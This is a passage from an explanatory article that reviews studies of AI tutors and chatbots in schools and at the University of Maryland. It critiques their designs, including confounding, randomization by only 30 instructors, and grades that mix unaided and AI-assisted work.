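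Tracking the same pupils for so long lets researchers compare each pupil's later scores with earlier ones, so a pupil who was always weak need not distort the result. But it can't separate the effect of AI use from that of other changes that happen at the same time. A pupil who loses interest in school may start using a chatbot to finish homework quickly, and would have done worse in exams anyway. Since 80% of pupils used AI, those who didn't were also unusual, and perhaps had stricter parents or no phone.

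Contractor and Reyes report that the losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did equally well in exams. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces practice, but also the idea that uninterested pupils both rush their homework and do badly in exams.

A similar comparison in Arizona had the opposite result. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that schools offered an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins to 6,000 middle-school pupils in 2025–26. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on an end-of-year test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the more frequent users may have been more motivated. However, some teachers assigned the tutor mainly to struggling pupils, which would make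 it look less effective.

### Course grades at Maryland

Jing Liu, who led the Arizona study, also led a randomized trial at the University of Maryland, which wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students. (This is a different group from the one that ran the fractions experiments.) In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer the assistant in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. The trial covered 2,379 students.

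Where instructors taught the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower in the same-course comparison. The loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for others.

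Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such large effects are not believable on their face because so few students used the assistant. Only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so just once. Most of the use came from one or two science and engineering courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it.

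If access affected only the students who used the assistant, the effect on them would be −0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about −2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. For comparison, the plain chatbot in the school mathematics trial lowered pupils' scores by 0.19 standard deviations.

So if the effect is real, it must have reached students who never opened the assistant. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant answered fewer questions or changed their assignments. An official assistant may also have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. Liu, Sweet and colleagues write that readers need to consider the wider availability of AI.

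The other possible explanation is chance. The trial included 2,379 students, but it randomized their instructors, and there were only 30. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, instructors' average grades vary with a standard deviation 0.4 times that among students. The difference between two groups of 15 instructors then has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2 ÷ 15), or about 0.15, however many students each instructor teaches. A gap of 0.29 would be only about two standard errors from zero. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but it leaves fewer instructors to compare, and one may still mark more strictly than another.

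The evidence for a fall in participation has a similar weakness, because an instructor who sets a quiz every week generates far more recorded activity than one who sets two exams, whatever the students are like. In the same-course comparison, students with access also viewed 0.37 standard deviations fewer pages on the course website. Some of that fall may be harmless, since students may have asked the assistant when an essay was due instead of looking it up, but that can't explain a fall in discussion posts or submitted assignments.

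Even a precise estimate of the effect on grades would not show what students could do alone. A course grade usually combines exams with homework, essays and participation, and students can use AI for much of that work. If they do, the grade partly measures assisted performance, and a student who learns less but hands in better homework could get the same grade. Where participation counts, a student who posts less in discussions loses marks without knowing any less. Instructors who mark on a curve also fix the average in advance, which can hide a real change in learning.

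Students in the comparison sections didn't have the university's assistant, but they could use ChatGPT whenever they liked, so the trial tested the effect of offering one more assistant to students who already had others. A shared final exam, taken under supervision and marked by people who didn't know which sections had the assistant, would have measured unaided performance much more cleanly, though the university would still have needed more than 30 instructors.
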